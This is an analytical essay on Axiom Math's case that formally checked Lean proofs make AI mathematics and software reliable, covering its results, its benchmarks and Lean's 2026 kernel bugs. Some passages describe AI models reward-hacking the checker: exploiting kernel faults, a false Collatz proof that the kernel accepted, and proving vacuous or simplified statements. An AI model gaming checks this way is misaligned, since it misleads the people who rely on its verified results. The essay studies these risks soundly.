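# Carina Hong's claims that formally verified reasoning makes AI more reliable

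## Hong's argument for machine-checked reasoning

Carina Hong is the founder and chief executive of Axiom Math, a company whose AI systems write mathematical proofs that a computer can check step by step. She argues that people can trust AI reasoning when it comes with such a proof. She says language models alone, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next, cannot give this assurance. She begins with pure mathematics and extends the argument to software, chip design and finance.

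Hong was born in China. She studied mathematics and physics at MIT, published nine papers and won the Morgan Prize for undergraduate research in mathematics. According to Thought Economics, she then took a master's degree in neuroscience at Oxford as a Rhodes Scholar. She later left a joint programme in law and mathematics at Stanford to build Axiom, which she founded in March 2025, as Ngo reported in *Building math AI startup* (2025). The company launched publicly that October with $64 million in seed funding. In March 2026 it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $1.6 billion. The venture firm Menlo Ventures led the round and announced it in *AI Will Write All the Code. Mathematics Will Prove It Works* (2026). Hong's colleagues include Ken Ono, a number theorist who once taught her and gave up a tenured professorship to join Axiom.

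### How a formal proof works

Mathematicians ordinarily write proofs in prose, and other mathematicians decide whether to believe them. This is slow. Hong put the wait for peer review at about two years in Latent Space's *Scaling Past Informal AI* (2026), an interview that she recorded the day after the March funding news. A formal proof replaces the prose with a language so exact that a program can check every step. Axiom uses Lean, which is both a programming language and a proof checker. Here is a Lean proof that two even numbers add up to an even number:

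```lean
theorem even_add_even (a b : Nat) : ∃ k : Nat, 2*a + 2*b = 2*k :=
  ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line states that for any two natural numbers a and b, there is some number k with 2a + 2b = 2k. Here 2a and 2b stand for any two even numbers. The second line proves the statement by setting k to a + b and using `omega`, a routine for whole-number arithmetic that comes with Lean, to prove the remaining equation, 2a + 2b = 2(a + b). If k is set to a instead, Lean returns an error, because 2a + 2b equals 2a only when b is zero.

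Routines like `omega` are complicated, but nobody has to trust them. Each one must turn its result into an explicit chain of elementary steps, which a small core program, the kernel, checks against a fixed set of logical rules. Only the kernel's check determines whether a proof passes. The kernel applies the same rules whether a professor, a search routine or a language model wrote the proof, so the method suits authors whom nobody has reason to trust.

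Lean relies on the Curry–Howard correspondence, which matches statements with types, the labels by which a programming language sorts its data, and proofs with programs. The example above is a small function that takes two numbers and returns a third, along with evidence that the third number does what the statement requires. Ordinary compilers reject a program that is declared to return a number but returns text. Lean performs the same kind of check with a much wider range of types, including ones that can express Fermat's Last Theorem.

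The kernel checks the statement as written, so people still have to judge whether it expresses what they meant. Lean also lets an author leave a gap, using the placeholder `sorry`, or declare a new axiom, which may be false. Hong made this caveat when she explained Lean to Latent Space, and Axiom and others have built tools that look for such gaps.

### The generate-and-check loop

The venture firm Madrona, an early investor in Axiom, recorded the panel *Can We Trust AI?* the day after the launch in October 2025. On the panel, Hong described how a model can use Lean to correct its proofs. The model writes a proof in Lean, which returns either a check mark or an error message. If there is an error, the model revises the proof and resubmits it until Lean accepts it or the budget runs out.

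Axiom's own system, AxiomProver, extends this basic loop by combining several language models that Axiom has trained further on Lean. It also splits a hard theorem into smaller goals, splits those again, and backtracks when a branch fails. Hong told Latent Space that the resulting trees had grown from 40 nodes to 4,000.

Hong's approach still uses ordinary language. In Madrona's *AGI Needs Formal Reasoning. Carina Hong is Building it at Axiom* (2026), a conversation with Axiom investor Matt McIlwain, she pointed to a method called "Draft, Sketch, and Prove". A model drafts an informal proof, turns it into a formal outline with gaps, and then fills the gaps. Better informal reasoning gives better drafts, so progress in ordinary language models helps Axiom too. Asked "why now?" in TWIML AI's *Building an AI Mathematician with Carina Hong* (2025), Hong had already cited stronger reasoning models,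 together with the spread of Lean and better code generation, as the trends that had come together.

The loop also produces training data. Every accepted proof is a worked example that the kernel has already verified, so Axiom can train the next version of its models on it. Schneidman, Xin and Cummins wrote in *Releasing AXLE* (2026) that Axiom's researchers had used the company's Lean-checking service to train new models before the company opened it to the public.

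Hong wants to add a second model, a conjecturer, that proposes new problems for the prover. The prover's successes would enlarge a library of known results, and the conjecturer would use its failures to choose what to propose next. This part remains a research problem. In Turing Post's *What AI Is Missing for Real Reasoning?*, an interview from late 2025, Hong acknowledged that when such a pair makes no progress, researchers struggle to tell whether the prover is too weak or the conjectures are bad. Lean can't settle this because it checks proofs and doesn't measure whether a question was worth asking.

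### Why Hong thinks language models need a checker

Hong's first argument against unaided language models, made on the October 2025 panel, is that developers train them to match what people prefer. She said that in mathematics, engineering, coding and quantitative finance "human preferences don't cut it", because an answer in those fields is right or wrong regardless of what people prefer. As evidence, she said that models could not produce correct intermediate steps for a really difficult high-school proof. That evidence is now outdated, because by her own later account a DeepSeek model working in ordinary language scored 103 out of 120 on the December 2025 Putnam, an undergraduate contest on which more than half of the entrants score zero.

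A machine can also judge a model's answer without relying on human preference, by comparing the number it gives with the right one. Hong accounted for this in the Turing Post interview, which strengthens her argument. A grader that checks only the final number misses errors in the steps. Suppose a model simplifies 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the two sixes. A proof checker would reject that step, but the grader sees a correct answer and awards full marks, so training reinforces a rule that fails on nearly every other fraction.

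Hong objects to using other models to check the steps mainly because of the cost. In October 2025 she spoke of 10,000 or 100,000 language-model agents "voting yes or no", which gets extremely expensive as the problems get harder. She gave no prices. If 101 judges make independent errors and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. But copies of one model do not make independent errors, and Hong has a point where they share a blind spot, because more votes then add cost without adding evidence. Axiom's founding essay, *Building The Reasoning Engine at Axiom*, emphasizes this weakness, arguing that model judges fail on genuinely new proofs because they match patterns.

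In the Latent Space interview, Hong also doubted that anyone could find an endless supply of human graders who understand a result in the Langlands program, a set of conjectures that connects number theory with other parts of mathematics. One of the hosts had asked why informal methods should ever stop making progress, and she had granted that, by definition, they would not for a laboratory with infinite resources. Her argument is therefore about limited resources. Elsewhere in the interview she made a stronger claim, saying of verified superintelligence that she did not think there was "any other possible future". Her reasons support the claim about resources but do not rule out other futures.

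Hong made her boldest claim in October 2025, when she said that it is impractical to have people read thousands of machine-written proofs of a thousand lines each, but that once Lean has accepted them "there is no chance it's incorrect". Ono similarly spoke to Physics Today of "absolute confidence" that a statement is or is not correct, though he added that he did not want to remove humans from judging. Read narrowly, Hong's claim is close to true, because the statement follows from the axioms if the kernel has no fault and the proof contains no hidden gap.

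The founding essay goes further, asserting that whenever a proof has remained stubbornly hard to formalize, the human original turned out to be wrong. Some were wrong, but Hong herself told Latent Space that one reason formal work stalls is that Lean's main mathematical library, Mathlib, still lacks many definitions in areas such as differential topology. A correct proof in such a field can be hard to formalize because the definitions it needs are missing.

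Hong extends her argument from single proofs to teams of AI agents. With verification, she said on the October panel, she could be sure that whatever passes "from agent A to agent B is correct". If each of 100 agents in a row has a 99 percent chance of doing its part correctly, and one error spoils the result, the whole chain succeeds only about 37 percent of the time (0.99 to the hundredth power). A check at every handover stops a false lemma before the next agent builds on it. It does not make the agents more capable, so a chain that would have ended in a wrong answer may now end in no answer, which is much better in mathematics.

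The check covers only what the agents have stated formally, and Hong says this has to include more than a result. She told McIlwain in 2026 that programs give outputs, while mathematics establishes properties of those outputs. Her example was that a number means little until someone knows it is her age. She thinks generative AI rests on probabilistic models and needs a deterministic component beside them.

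### Learning from little data

Models have very little Lean to learn from. Hong estimated in October 2025 that the internet held about one trillion tokens (the word fragments that models process) of Python, a common programming language, and perhaps 10 million tokens of Lean, a ratio of 100,000 to one. Translating ordinary mathematics into Lean would supply more training material, but models that have seen little Lean translate it poorly. Hong did not want to pay experts to write the missing proofs by hand, and bet on generating them automatically.

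She expects rewards based on checked proofs to make up for the shortage. Human ratings include the raters' mistakes, and a correct final answer can hide bad reasoning, but an accepted proof reliably shows that every step is valid. Models can also train on machine-written proofs that pass the check without getting worse, a common risk when they train on their own unfiltered output. Menlo Ventures described the result as "many orders of magnitude" more verified data than all earlier human-made sources combined, but gave no count.

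By March 2026 Hong was presenting this as a performance advantage. She told Latent Space that verified generation brings "higher sample efficiency", meaning that a model learns more from each example, and that this lets a startup with less computing power and data match or beat a large laboratory. Her main evidence was AxiomProver's full marks on the same Putnam exam.

One contest is weak evidence for a claim about efficiency, and the comparison omits earlier training. AxiomProver builds on language models that other organizations had already trained on enormous amounts of text and code, so the 10 million tokens of Lean are a small part of what the system has learned from. A fair test would train two copies of one model with equal amounts of computing, one on checked proofs and the other on informally graded ones. Hong reports no such experiment in her interviews. She told Thought Economics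 that research shows better sample efficiency when natural language is paired with a verifiable language, but she did not name the studies.

The mechanism is also limited because a checker can reward a proof only after the model has found one. The model will always fail on problems far beyond its ability, so the conjecturer's job of supplying problems of the right difficulty matters about as much as the accuracy of the reward.

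### Hallucination and "scaling brilliance"

Hong does not describe her company as a remedy for hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, although a proof checker looks like an obvious one. Recalling how she came to formal theorem proving around 2022 or 2023, she told McIlwain that her "main motivation has never been about hallucination". She expected hallucination to become "a controlled problem" anyway, because people would not put up with it forever.

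Hong told Latent Space that verification was about "scaling brilliance", not "lousiness". She contrasted this with the rival company Harmonic, which by her account had introduced its formal methods as an answer to hallucination. Her model is Srinivasa Ramanujan, the self-taught Indian mathematician who arrived in Cambridge with astonishing formulas and little practice in proof. She argued that learning to prove things made him more powerful because it turned his intuitions into theorems that later mathematicians could build on. In Latent Space's written introduction, the hosts admitted that "scaling brilliance" had sounded like marketing to them until they saw that results compound only when the next person can rely on them.

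So reliability matters to Hong chiefly as a means to a machine that accumulates mathematics, which it can't do with unreliable results. This also makes sense of the one place where she sounds more like her investors. In the Thought Economics interview, she called hallucination "a persistent risk" of informal methods, but she was explaining why consistent correctness would take more effort and resources without formal proof.

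Menlo Ventures, Hong's lead investor, describes Axiom's approach differently, writing in March 2026 that "It cannot hallucinate". SiliconANGLE's *Verifiable AI startup Axiom raises $200M to prove AI-generated code is safe* (2026) reported that the aim was to eliminate the risk of hallucinations "once and for all". Podcasts put the same promise in their titles, including The MAD Podcast's *AI That Can Prove It's Right* (2026) and Gradient Dissent's *The $64M Bet on an AI That Has to Be Right* (2026). Axiom's own discovery team, which searches for new mathematical examples without using Lean, also wrote that provers "never hallucinate".

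Taken literally, Menlo Ventures' slogan is wrong about the models but roughly right about what gets past the checker. The language models inside AxiomProver propose false steps all the time, which is why the loop needs error messages. Menlo Ventures itself describes catching flawed proofs a few lines before the slogan. The kernel also checks only the Lean code, not an English summary of a theorem or a claim that nobody had proved it before.

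Unlike investors who lead with hallucination, Madrona bases its case in *Why We Invested in Axiom* on a shortage of sophisticated reasoning, and describes current AI as "designed to sound human, not think rigorously". This is much closer to Hong's view. On the October panel, she spoke about the "scarcity of outlier human reasoners" and said that Ramanujan and Évariste Galois, a founder of group theory, had died young.

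Menlo and Hong make opposite forecasts about hallucination. Menlo calls it "architectural", writes that it is not going away, and bases much of its commercial case on that claim. Hong expects it to come under control. If she is right, demand for a fix will shrink as ordinary models improve, and Axiom will have to justify itself by what its provers can discover and build.

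## How far proof checking makes AI mathematics reliable

A proof checker can make an unreliable model useful because it throws out most of the model's mistakes. How well this works depends on how often a wrong proof gets past the checker. Suppose a model's proof is right with probability p, and the checker accepts all of the right proofs and a fraction e of the wrong ones. An accepted proof is then right with probability

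p / (p + (1 − p)e)

Suppose a model attempts 10,000 proofs and is right one time in a hundred, so 100 proofs are right and 9,900 are wrong. A referee who misses 5 percent of the wrong proofs accepts 495 of them along with the 100 right ones, so only about 17 percent of the accepted proofs are right. A checker that misses one wrong proof in a million will probably accept none of the 9,900, and over 99.9 percent of the proofs it accepts are right, even though the model is no better. If the referee stayed and the model became right half the time, about 95 percent of the accepted proofs would be right, which is still worse than the original model with the better checker.

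This arithmetic favours Hong, but e is an average over the wrong proofs that a model happens to write, so it depends on the model as well as the checker. A kernel catches practically all ordinary mistakes. However, a few wrong proofs exploit a fault in the checker itself, and a model that searches for anything the checker will accept is more likely to find one. If a model makes a million independent attempts to prove a false statement, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one is accepted is about 63 percent. Training can make this worse, because a model rewarded for every accepted proof is also rewarded for proofs that exploit a fault in the checker.

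An accepted proof is also less likely to be right when the problem is harder. If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of proving a famous conjecture, and the checker accepts one in a million wrong proofs, then an accepted proof has about a 50% chance of being right.

### Axiom's results

Axiom's best-known result is on the Putnam exam of December 2025, which has 12 problems worth ten points each. AxiomProver, which had to write its solutions in Lean, solved eight problems within the time limit and the other four later. Hong compares its total of 120 points with 110 for the best student and 103 for DeepSeek's model. The eight solutions completed in time are worth 80 points, which is less than either of those scores. The hosts of Latent Space noted that nobody knows what the students or the other systems would have scored with more time. Hong told Thought Economics that the score was 90, which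 does not match the count of eight. The result shows that a formal system could compete with the best informal ones by the end of 2025, but not that it was ahead of them.

On the day of the exam, Axiom relied on the Axiom Lean Engine (AXLE), its own service for running and checking Lean proofs. Hong told Latent Space that the team could not have finished eight problems in time without it. Schneidman and colleagues opened AXLE to the public for free on 5 March 2026. Some of its 14 or so tools repair broken Lean code or extract theorems from a file. Another, `verify_proof`, looks for ways a file can compile without proving its theorem, such as an axiom that assumes the answer. Hong said that it runs about 100 times faster than Comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted authors. A prover that makes thousands of attempts needs that speed, but it does not make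 the check stricter.

Contest problems have known answers, so research problems are a better test. In February 2026 AxiomProver proved Fel's conjecture, an open problem. Harvey (2026), in *Axiom.AI Just Solved a Math Problem No Human Could Crack*, reported that AxiomProver's inputs included a plain-language description of the problem and a one-line instruction to state and prove the conjecture in Lean. AxiomProver therefore wrote the formal statement as well as the proof. Hong told Latent Space that a person has to check such a statement by eye because, unlike a proof, it can't be tested by running it.

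By the spring of 2026, five leading journals had accepted papers built on AxiomProver's proofs, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*. Axiom's mathematicians write each paper around the Lean proof. Ono said that in some cases the system had gone from an open problem to a complete checked proof on its own in roughly 24 hours. Referees also judge whether a result is new and worth publishing, which Lean cannot do.

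Axiom has also checked old proofs. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree" once each knows the other's conclusion, knows that the other knows it, and so on. When Axiom formalized the theorem for EconLib, its library of economic theory, the system flagged an assumption that Aumann had stated but never proved. Fortune's *Economists have been teaching a broken proof for 50 years* (2026) treated this as a serious failure. Scott Kominers, a Harvard economist who has taught the theorem dozens of times, found his colleagues calmer. They thought the assumption was sensible and supposed that Aumann knew it. An unproved step doesn't make a theorem false, but economists had used this theorem for decades without filling the gap, and finding such gaps is useful.

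Later in 2026 Axiom Math moved on to much larger bodies of mathematics. In November its home page listed Lean formalizations of Faltings' theorem, which says that certain equations have only finitely many rational solutions, and of the minimal model program, a way of classifying the shapes that polynomial equations define. It also listed a post on what its "CFSG corpus" makes possible. CFSG is the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof is spread over thousands of journal pages, and few people have ever understood all of it. Human refereeing is weakest on a proof like this, so a proof checker can help most there.

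Lean's website hosts a public leaderboard for this kind of work. AxiomProver ranked first in November 2026, with 264 problems solved. They include the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a line segment in every direction, and John Milnor's discovery of "exotic" seven-dimensional spheres. Most of the problems already have published proofs, so the ranking measures formalization more than discovery. It also puts Axiom's rival Harmonic at a disadvantage because, according to Lean's page about the benchmark, the maintainer typically dropped any problem that Harmonic's system Aristotle could solve in a single query.

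### The Erdős episode

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of problems, and mathematicians keep a public database of which ones remain open. Late in 2025 Harmonic announced that it had solved two of them, numbers 124 and 481. Axiom tried both to see whether its own young system could match a competitor's, and was surprised when AxiomProver solved them. But other mathematicians had already solved both problems. Hong told Latent Space that Axiom had trusted Harmonic's literature search, and that "we should own it".

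Axiom made the same mistake again, this time without Harmonic. It worked with a mathematician, whom Hong called Professor Miller, on the paper "Dead Ends in Square-Free Walks". After it was published, a reader pointed to an online forum post showing that a result from 1936 already answered the paper's question.

Nobody found an error in the proofs in either case. The mistake was claiming that the problems were open, which Lean cannot check. This mistake is easy to make with Erdős problems, because an old theorem may settle one without mentioning it. In Science Friday's *Could AI make mathematicians obsolete*, the mathematician Daniel Litt counted about three Erdős problems that AI had solved entirely on its own and another six or seven that people had solved with its help. For others, he said, AI tools had found the solutions in existing papers. Hong said that Axiom became extremely careful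 after the incident and mostly avoided Erdős problems.

### General models catch up

In October 2025 Hong doubted that language models could complete a very hard high-school proof. Within a year, general-purpose models were solving research problems that had been open for decades. In the spring of 2026 OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had solved the planar unit distance problem. Erdős posed this problem in 1946, asking how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Harvard used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when a polynomial map can be reversed. Several independent mathematicians have verified the disproof, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*.

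On 1 August OpenAI published ten more results, on problems where progress had stalled for at least a decade. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* gives the stated computing cost as about $2,000 for all ten. In September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which concerns whether smooth solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down.

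These results contradict what Hong said about the models' abilities and weaken her argument that informal methods need far more resources. Two thousand dollars is very little for ten research results, although that covers only running the model, not the enormous cost of training it.

However, they support her claims about checking. OpenAI supplied a Lean proof with each of its ten August results. It also fully formalized its Navier–Stokes solution in Lean, as Lance Fortnow reported in Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). Lean was less necessary for the Jacobian result because anyone can test an explicit counterexample by calculation. A reader is much more likely to miss an error in a long proof that something is always true.

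General models have also become good at writing Lean. On 26 June 2026 Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced that he had steered ChatGPT to a complete formalization of the Erdős counterexample, assuming only the standard axioms. This surprised a writer whose essay was reposted on skybrian-links. The writer had worked for a year on formalizing class field theory, a part of number theory with no known short proofs, and in 2025 formalizing its global half had seemed like "a fantasy". Anthropic has since announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean.

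Whether all this supports specialised training on formal proofs depends on how the laboratories trained their models. Hong suggested to Latent Space that they were still relying on informal proofs and not training models to write Lean directly. If so, general ability was enough, and Axiom's specialised training gave it an early lead that others could close. If the laboratories did reward their models for checked proofs, their success supports Hong's method but removes her company's advantage, because much larger competitors also use that method. Axiom's place on the leaderboard is some evidence that specialisation still helps. The evidence for checking proofs is much stronger, because companies with quite different models have all chosen to do it. Ono told Axios that OpenAI's solution of the unit distance problem was an "exciting development", and described Axiom's own work as "complementary,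 but different".

### The faults found in Lean in 2026

Between 22 July and 14 September 2026, Lean's developers released fixes for five soundness bugs, four in the kernel and one in the software it runs on. AI helped people find most of them. Patrick Hulin found the first with GPT-5.6 Sol, and version 4.32.1 fixed it on 22 July. According to Lean's release notes (2026), an attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such programs could already cheat in more direct ways. Proofs checked with Comparator, which keeps such programs separate from the kernel, were safe from this bug.

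The second bug got much more attention. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start from any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" that he had produced with AI assistance. It contained no declared gaps and the kernel accepted it, but it proved nothing about Collatz because it exploited a missing check in how the kernel handles one complicated kind of definition. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short example and reported the bug, which was fixed the same day in version 4.32.2. According to Lean's release notes, the bug worked even against Comparator.

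The false Collatz proof had also passed an older copy of nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, wrote in a postmortem quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that nanoda had a bug unrelated to the kernel's. Its maintainers had fixed that bug about a week before the kernel bug came to light. The Lean team pushed a fix for the kernel within an hour of the report. De Moura concluded that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users must keep both programs up to date.

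His reply is fair about the speed of the repair but slightly overstates the checkers' independence. If each of two checkers misses one wrong proof in a million, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same one only once in a trillion. That calculation doesn't apply when somebody builds a proof to exploit the weaknesses of both. The alternative checkers also aren't all fully independent. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same fault as the kernel because its author had carried over that part of the code.

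In September, version 4.34.0 closed three more ways to get Lean to accept a false proof. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found all three with the company's internal models. According to Lean's release notes, they all need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician writing ordinary Lean would not run into them. The checker nanoda also accepted one of these false proofs. The release also added checks inside the kernel.

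The same month, the security firm Trail of Bits published a joke proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that one of Lean's text-handling functions gave a different answer when compiled than its mathematical definition gave, and the "proof" used this contradiction. The flaw was not in Lean's kernel. Lean's list of the proof's assumptions would have shown an extra one, which amounts to trusting the compiler. Lean's developers fixed the more dangerous part of the problem in about three hours and the rest within five days.

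Other proof assistants have had such bugs too. Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle. Lean's developers now run a public test, the Kernel Arena, which gives competing checkers a mixture of valid and invalid proofs. The developers rank the checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject and how fast they run.

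People who work on these tools disagree about whether such repairs will keep pace with AI. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, from September 2026, two specialists, Max and Thomas, bet $256 on the question. Max wins if, within a year, a flawed AI-written Lean proof passes Comparator and at least two experienced Lean programmers discuss it for at least 48 hours before anyone finds the flaw. He expects models trained on Lean to cheat, as models have in other kinds of training. He also thinks it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs by looking for them or some turned up while a model was being trained to maximize its reward.

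Thomas, who writes and reviews Lean tools for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating. But he thinks experts would notice quickly, because they can inspect a suspicious Lean proof in many ways, and a trick that gets past the kernel tends to look odd when checked another way. The Collatz case fits his view, since writing its faulty definition as ordinary Lean code produces an error, and reviewers, including Claude, could tell that the proof was a cheat.

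I would give Thomas's argument more weight when experts examine a proof closely, and Max's more weight for the millions of proofs that a model writes in training and nobody reads.

After a kernel is repaired, anyone can recheck old proofs by running the stored files through the new version, a protection that refereed papers lack.

### What a check leaves out

Readers usually learn about a result from the prose around it, so even with a perfect kernel, an English summary can overstate the theorem that the Lean file proves. The problem grows with length, since nobody will read 13 million lines of Lean. Hong told Latent Space that Axiom uses a model to summarise large blocks of Lean in English. Translating a summary back into Lean and comparing it with the original catches some errors, but models do both translations, so the kernel doesn't guarantee that the summary is accurate.

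People also have to check a paper's citations and judge its importance, since a paper can credit the wrong author or prove something dull even if its proof is valid.

A reader learns even less when Lean rejects a proof than when it accepts one. Lean may reject a proof because the reasoning is wrong, because the author skipped a step that a human would fill in, or because the library lacks a definition. To show that a statement is false, someone has to prove its negation. AxiomProver had no accepted proof for four of the 12 Putnam problems when the exam time ran out, but it later solved all four.

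## From theorems to software, hardware and finance

Hong's case for moving from pure mathematics into engineering builds on her distinction between outputs and properties. On the October 2025 Madrona panel, she said language models are good at producing a program's output but can't prove that it has the property somebody wants. A theorem prover could supply that proof.

Her reason for training the prover on mathematics is economic. Data about chips and large software systems has commercial value, while mathematics "is kind of free", as she told McIlwain in the 2026 Madrona conversation. If skill at proving theorems carries over to code and circuits, Axiom can train on free material and sell in fields where data is expensive. She did not expect the skill to carry over to everything, and said such training would not produce a good poet. Madrona, one of her investors, sounded surer in *Axiom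 Math and the Founders Who Work at the Frontier*, an announcement of the March 2026 funding that treated the transfer to code as already demonstrated.

### One proof for every input

A test runs a program on one input and compares the result with the right answer. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 10^22 years. A proof can cover every input without running the program on each one, because it is derived from the program's instructions.

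A program can sort numbers by inserting them one at a time into a growing list. The list starts empty, and an empty list is in order. If the list is in order after some number of insertions, it is still in order after the next one, because the program puts the new number just before the first larger one, or at the end if there is none. These two steps prove by mathematical induction that the list is in order after any number of insertions.

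Byron Cook, who leads Amazon's work on automated reasoning, said on the panel that this kind of proof suits properties such as a system encrypting all the data it stores or a program never corrupting its memory.

Proofs can also find bugs that tests miss. In *Maestro*, Li, Shui and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write and verify push–relabel, a standard algorithm for calculating the most that can flow through a network. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 both wrote the textbook version, which passed every test that another agent devised. But some steps of the proof failed, and an agent found a network on which the program violated its specification. Opus 5 then repaired the program, and the system proved the new version correct.

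The specification was unusual because it handled a link listed twice differently than the textbook definition does. The failed proof showed that the program and the specification did not match, and only somebody who knew what the program was for could decide which to change.

### The specification gap

Suppose somebody wants a sorting program and specifies only that its output must be in order. This program meets the specification by throwing its input away:

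```lean
def badSort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem badSort_ordered (xs : List Nat) :
    (badSort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) :=
  List.Pairwise.nil
```

Given [3, 1, 2], `badSort` returns an empty list. Lean accepts the proof because an empty list contains no two numbers in the wrong order. To fix this, the specification must also require each number to occur as often in the output as in the input. Requiring only that the same numbers occur would allow a program to turn [3, 1, 1] into [1, 3]. Even the corrected specification doesn't limit running time, so a program too slow to use would still pass.

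The specification gap is the difference between what somebody stated formally and what people wanted. Hong acknowledges it, telling Latent Space that "humans are bad at specifying everything we want."

Sorting is an easy case because everybody agrees on what it means. Cook's example was a chatbot that answers questions about the Family and Medical Leave Act, the American law on unpaid leave. He said he could systematically remove the chatbot's false statements, but first he had to encode the law's rules, which has typically been hard. For instance, the Act covers people who have worked for their employer for at least 12 months, but those months need not be consecutive. If the encoding required an unbroken year, some people would get the wrong answer even though its proof was valid.

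Formal work can be as sloppy as any other kind. A model that can't verify a complicated program may instead verify a simpler one that leaves out the complicated parts, where the bugs were. It may also add an assumption that never holds. For example, a theorem about all lists with fewer than zero elements is true of any program, and the kernel will accept it.

AI can help people find faulty specifications. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) used three AI agents to audit CLEVER, a benchmark of 161 programming problems with human-written specifications. The audit found arguable errors in 80 of those specifications, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every one. The best agent, which ran Claude Opus 4.6, wrote arguably valid specifications for 159 of the 161 problems.

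This is good evidence that models can now criticise specifications better than the experts who wrote this set, at least for short functions. The figure of 159 is less certain than the 80, because the agents judged whether their own specifications were valid and the researchers then inspected those judgments. The audit also found 13 problems whose English descriptions had more than one reasonable reading. A model can point out these ambiguities, but the person who wants the program has to resolve them.

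In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, suggests another way to narrow the gap, which is to use a slow but obviously correct program as the specification. For sorting, this program could try every arrangement of the list until it found one in order. It would be easy to understand but far too slow to use, since 20 different numbers have about 2.4 × 10^18 arrangements. An AI system could then write a fast program and prove that it always gives the same answer as the slow one.

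### What the Verina scores measure

Hong's main evidence that mathematical skill carries over to software is a score on Verina (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 189 small programming problems in Lean. It has separate tasks for writing code, specifications and proofs. In the proof task, a model receives a description of the problem, a finished program and a formal specification, and must prove that the program meets the specification. In the specification task, it must write the specification from the description.

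Ye and colleagues graded those specifications on soundness and completeness. A sound specification accepts only correct programs, and a complete one accepts all correct programs. A specification that requires only a sorted output is complete but unsound, because it accepts every correct sorting program and also `badSort`. OpenAI's o3 wrote sound and complete specifications for 52.3 percent of the problems but completed only 4.9 percent of the proofs. The best specialised prover, Goedel Prover V2, completed 11.2 percent of the proofs on its first attempt.

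Hong said that Axiom had solved 187 of the 189, or about 99 percent, compared with 11 or 12 percent for earlier provers. It isn't entirely clear what she was counting. Latent Space reported the number as a score on the proof task, while ZenML's summary of the interview counted problems that AxiomProver had solved "with both code and proof".

ZenML's account fits better with the results from Axiom's rival, Harmonic. *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that Harmonic's system proved 160 of the supplied programs correct and showed that another 23 did not meet their specifications. The theorems for those 23 are false, so no prover could have proved more than 166 of the theorems as Harmonic received them. A system that writes its own programs can avoid the faulty ones, which would explain Axiom's higher number. A corrected version of the benchmark would also explain it.

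One of the 23 failures involved a program that picks the most frequent numbers in a list. In [4, 1, 2, 1, 4], both 4 and 1 occur twice. The specification required 4 to come first because it appears first, and the supplied program broke this rule. Harmonic attributed the failure to the specification, but a developer who wanted ties in order of appearance would consider the program wrong.

On either reading, Axiom's score does not measure how well its system writes specifications, because Verina supplied them. The comparison with older models is also out of date. In October 2026 Li and colleagues gave Verina's specifications to ordinary coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running four general-purpose models. The agents had to write both the program and the proof, and they solved all 189 problems with each model.

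So Verina is no longer evidence that specialised mathematical training gives Axiom an advantage in software. Hong could still be right that mathematics transfers to software, since general models also learn from a great deal of it. But they learn from even more code, and their Verina scores don't isolate the effect of the mathematics. A better test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one with extra mathematics, and compare them on code.

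Ye and colleagues warned that their problems were simple and self-contained, unlike real verification projects. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) built a harder test. They had AI write solutions to programming puzzles in Rust, a language for fast, memory-safe software, and translated the programs into Lean. The proofs had to cover details that textbook functions leave out, such as numbers that overflow and positions that fall outside a list.

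Their prover, which ran Claude Fable 5 without extra training, had settled all 189 Verina problems by proof or refutation. On a sample of 2,000 statements about the translated programs, it proved 52.7 percent within half an hour each. The rate was 66.7 percent for programs that solved easy puzzles and 37.6 percent for programs that solved hard ones. Since AI also wrote the specifications, some of the statements the prover failed to prove may be false.

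Money is becoming less of an obstacle. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 proved 49 of the 50 problems that had the longest reference proofs in another Rust benchmark, at a median cost of 92 cents. Those reference proofs had been public since May, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

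Provers will always fail on some programs, however good they become. By Rice's theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program sorts correctly. Take any program P, and build a new program that first runs P and then sorts its input. The new program sorts correctly exactly when P eventually stops. The checker could therefore determine whether any program stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

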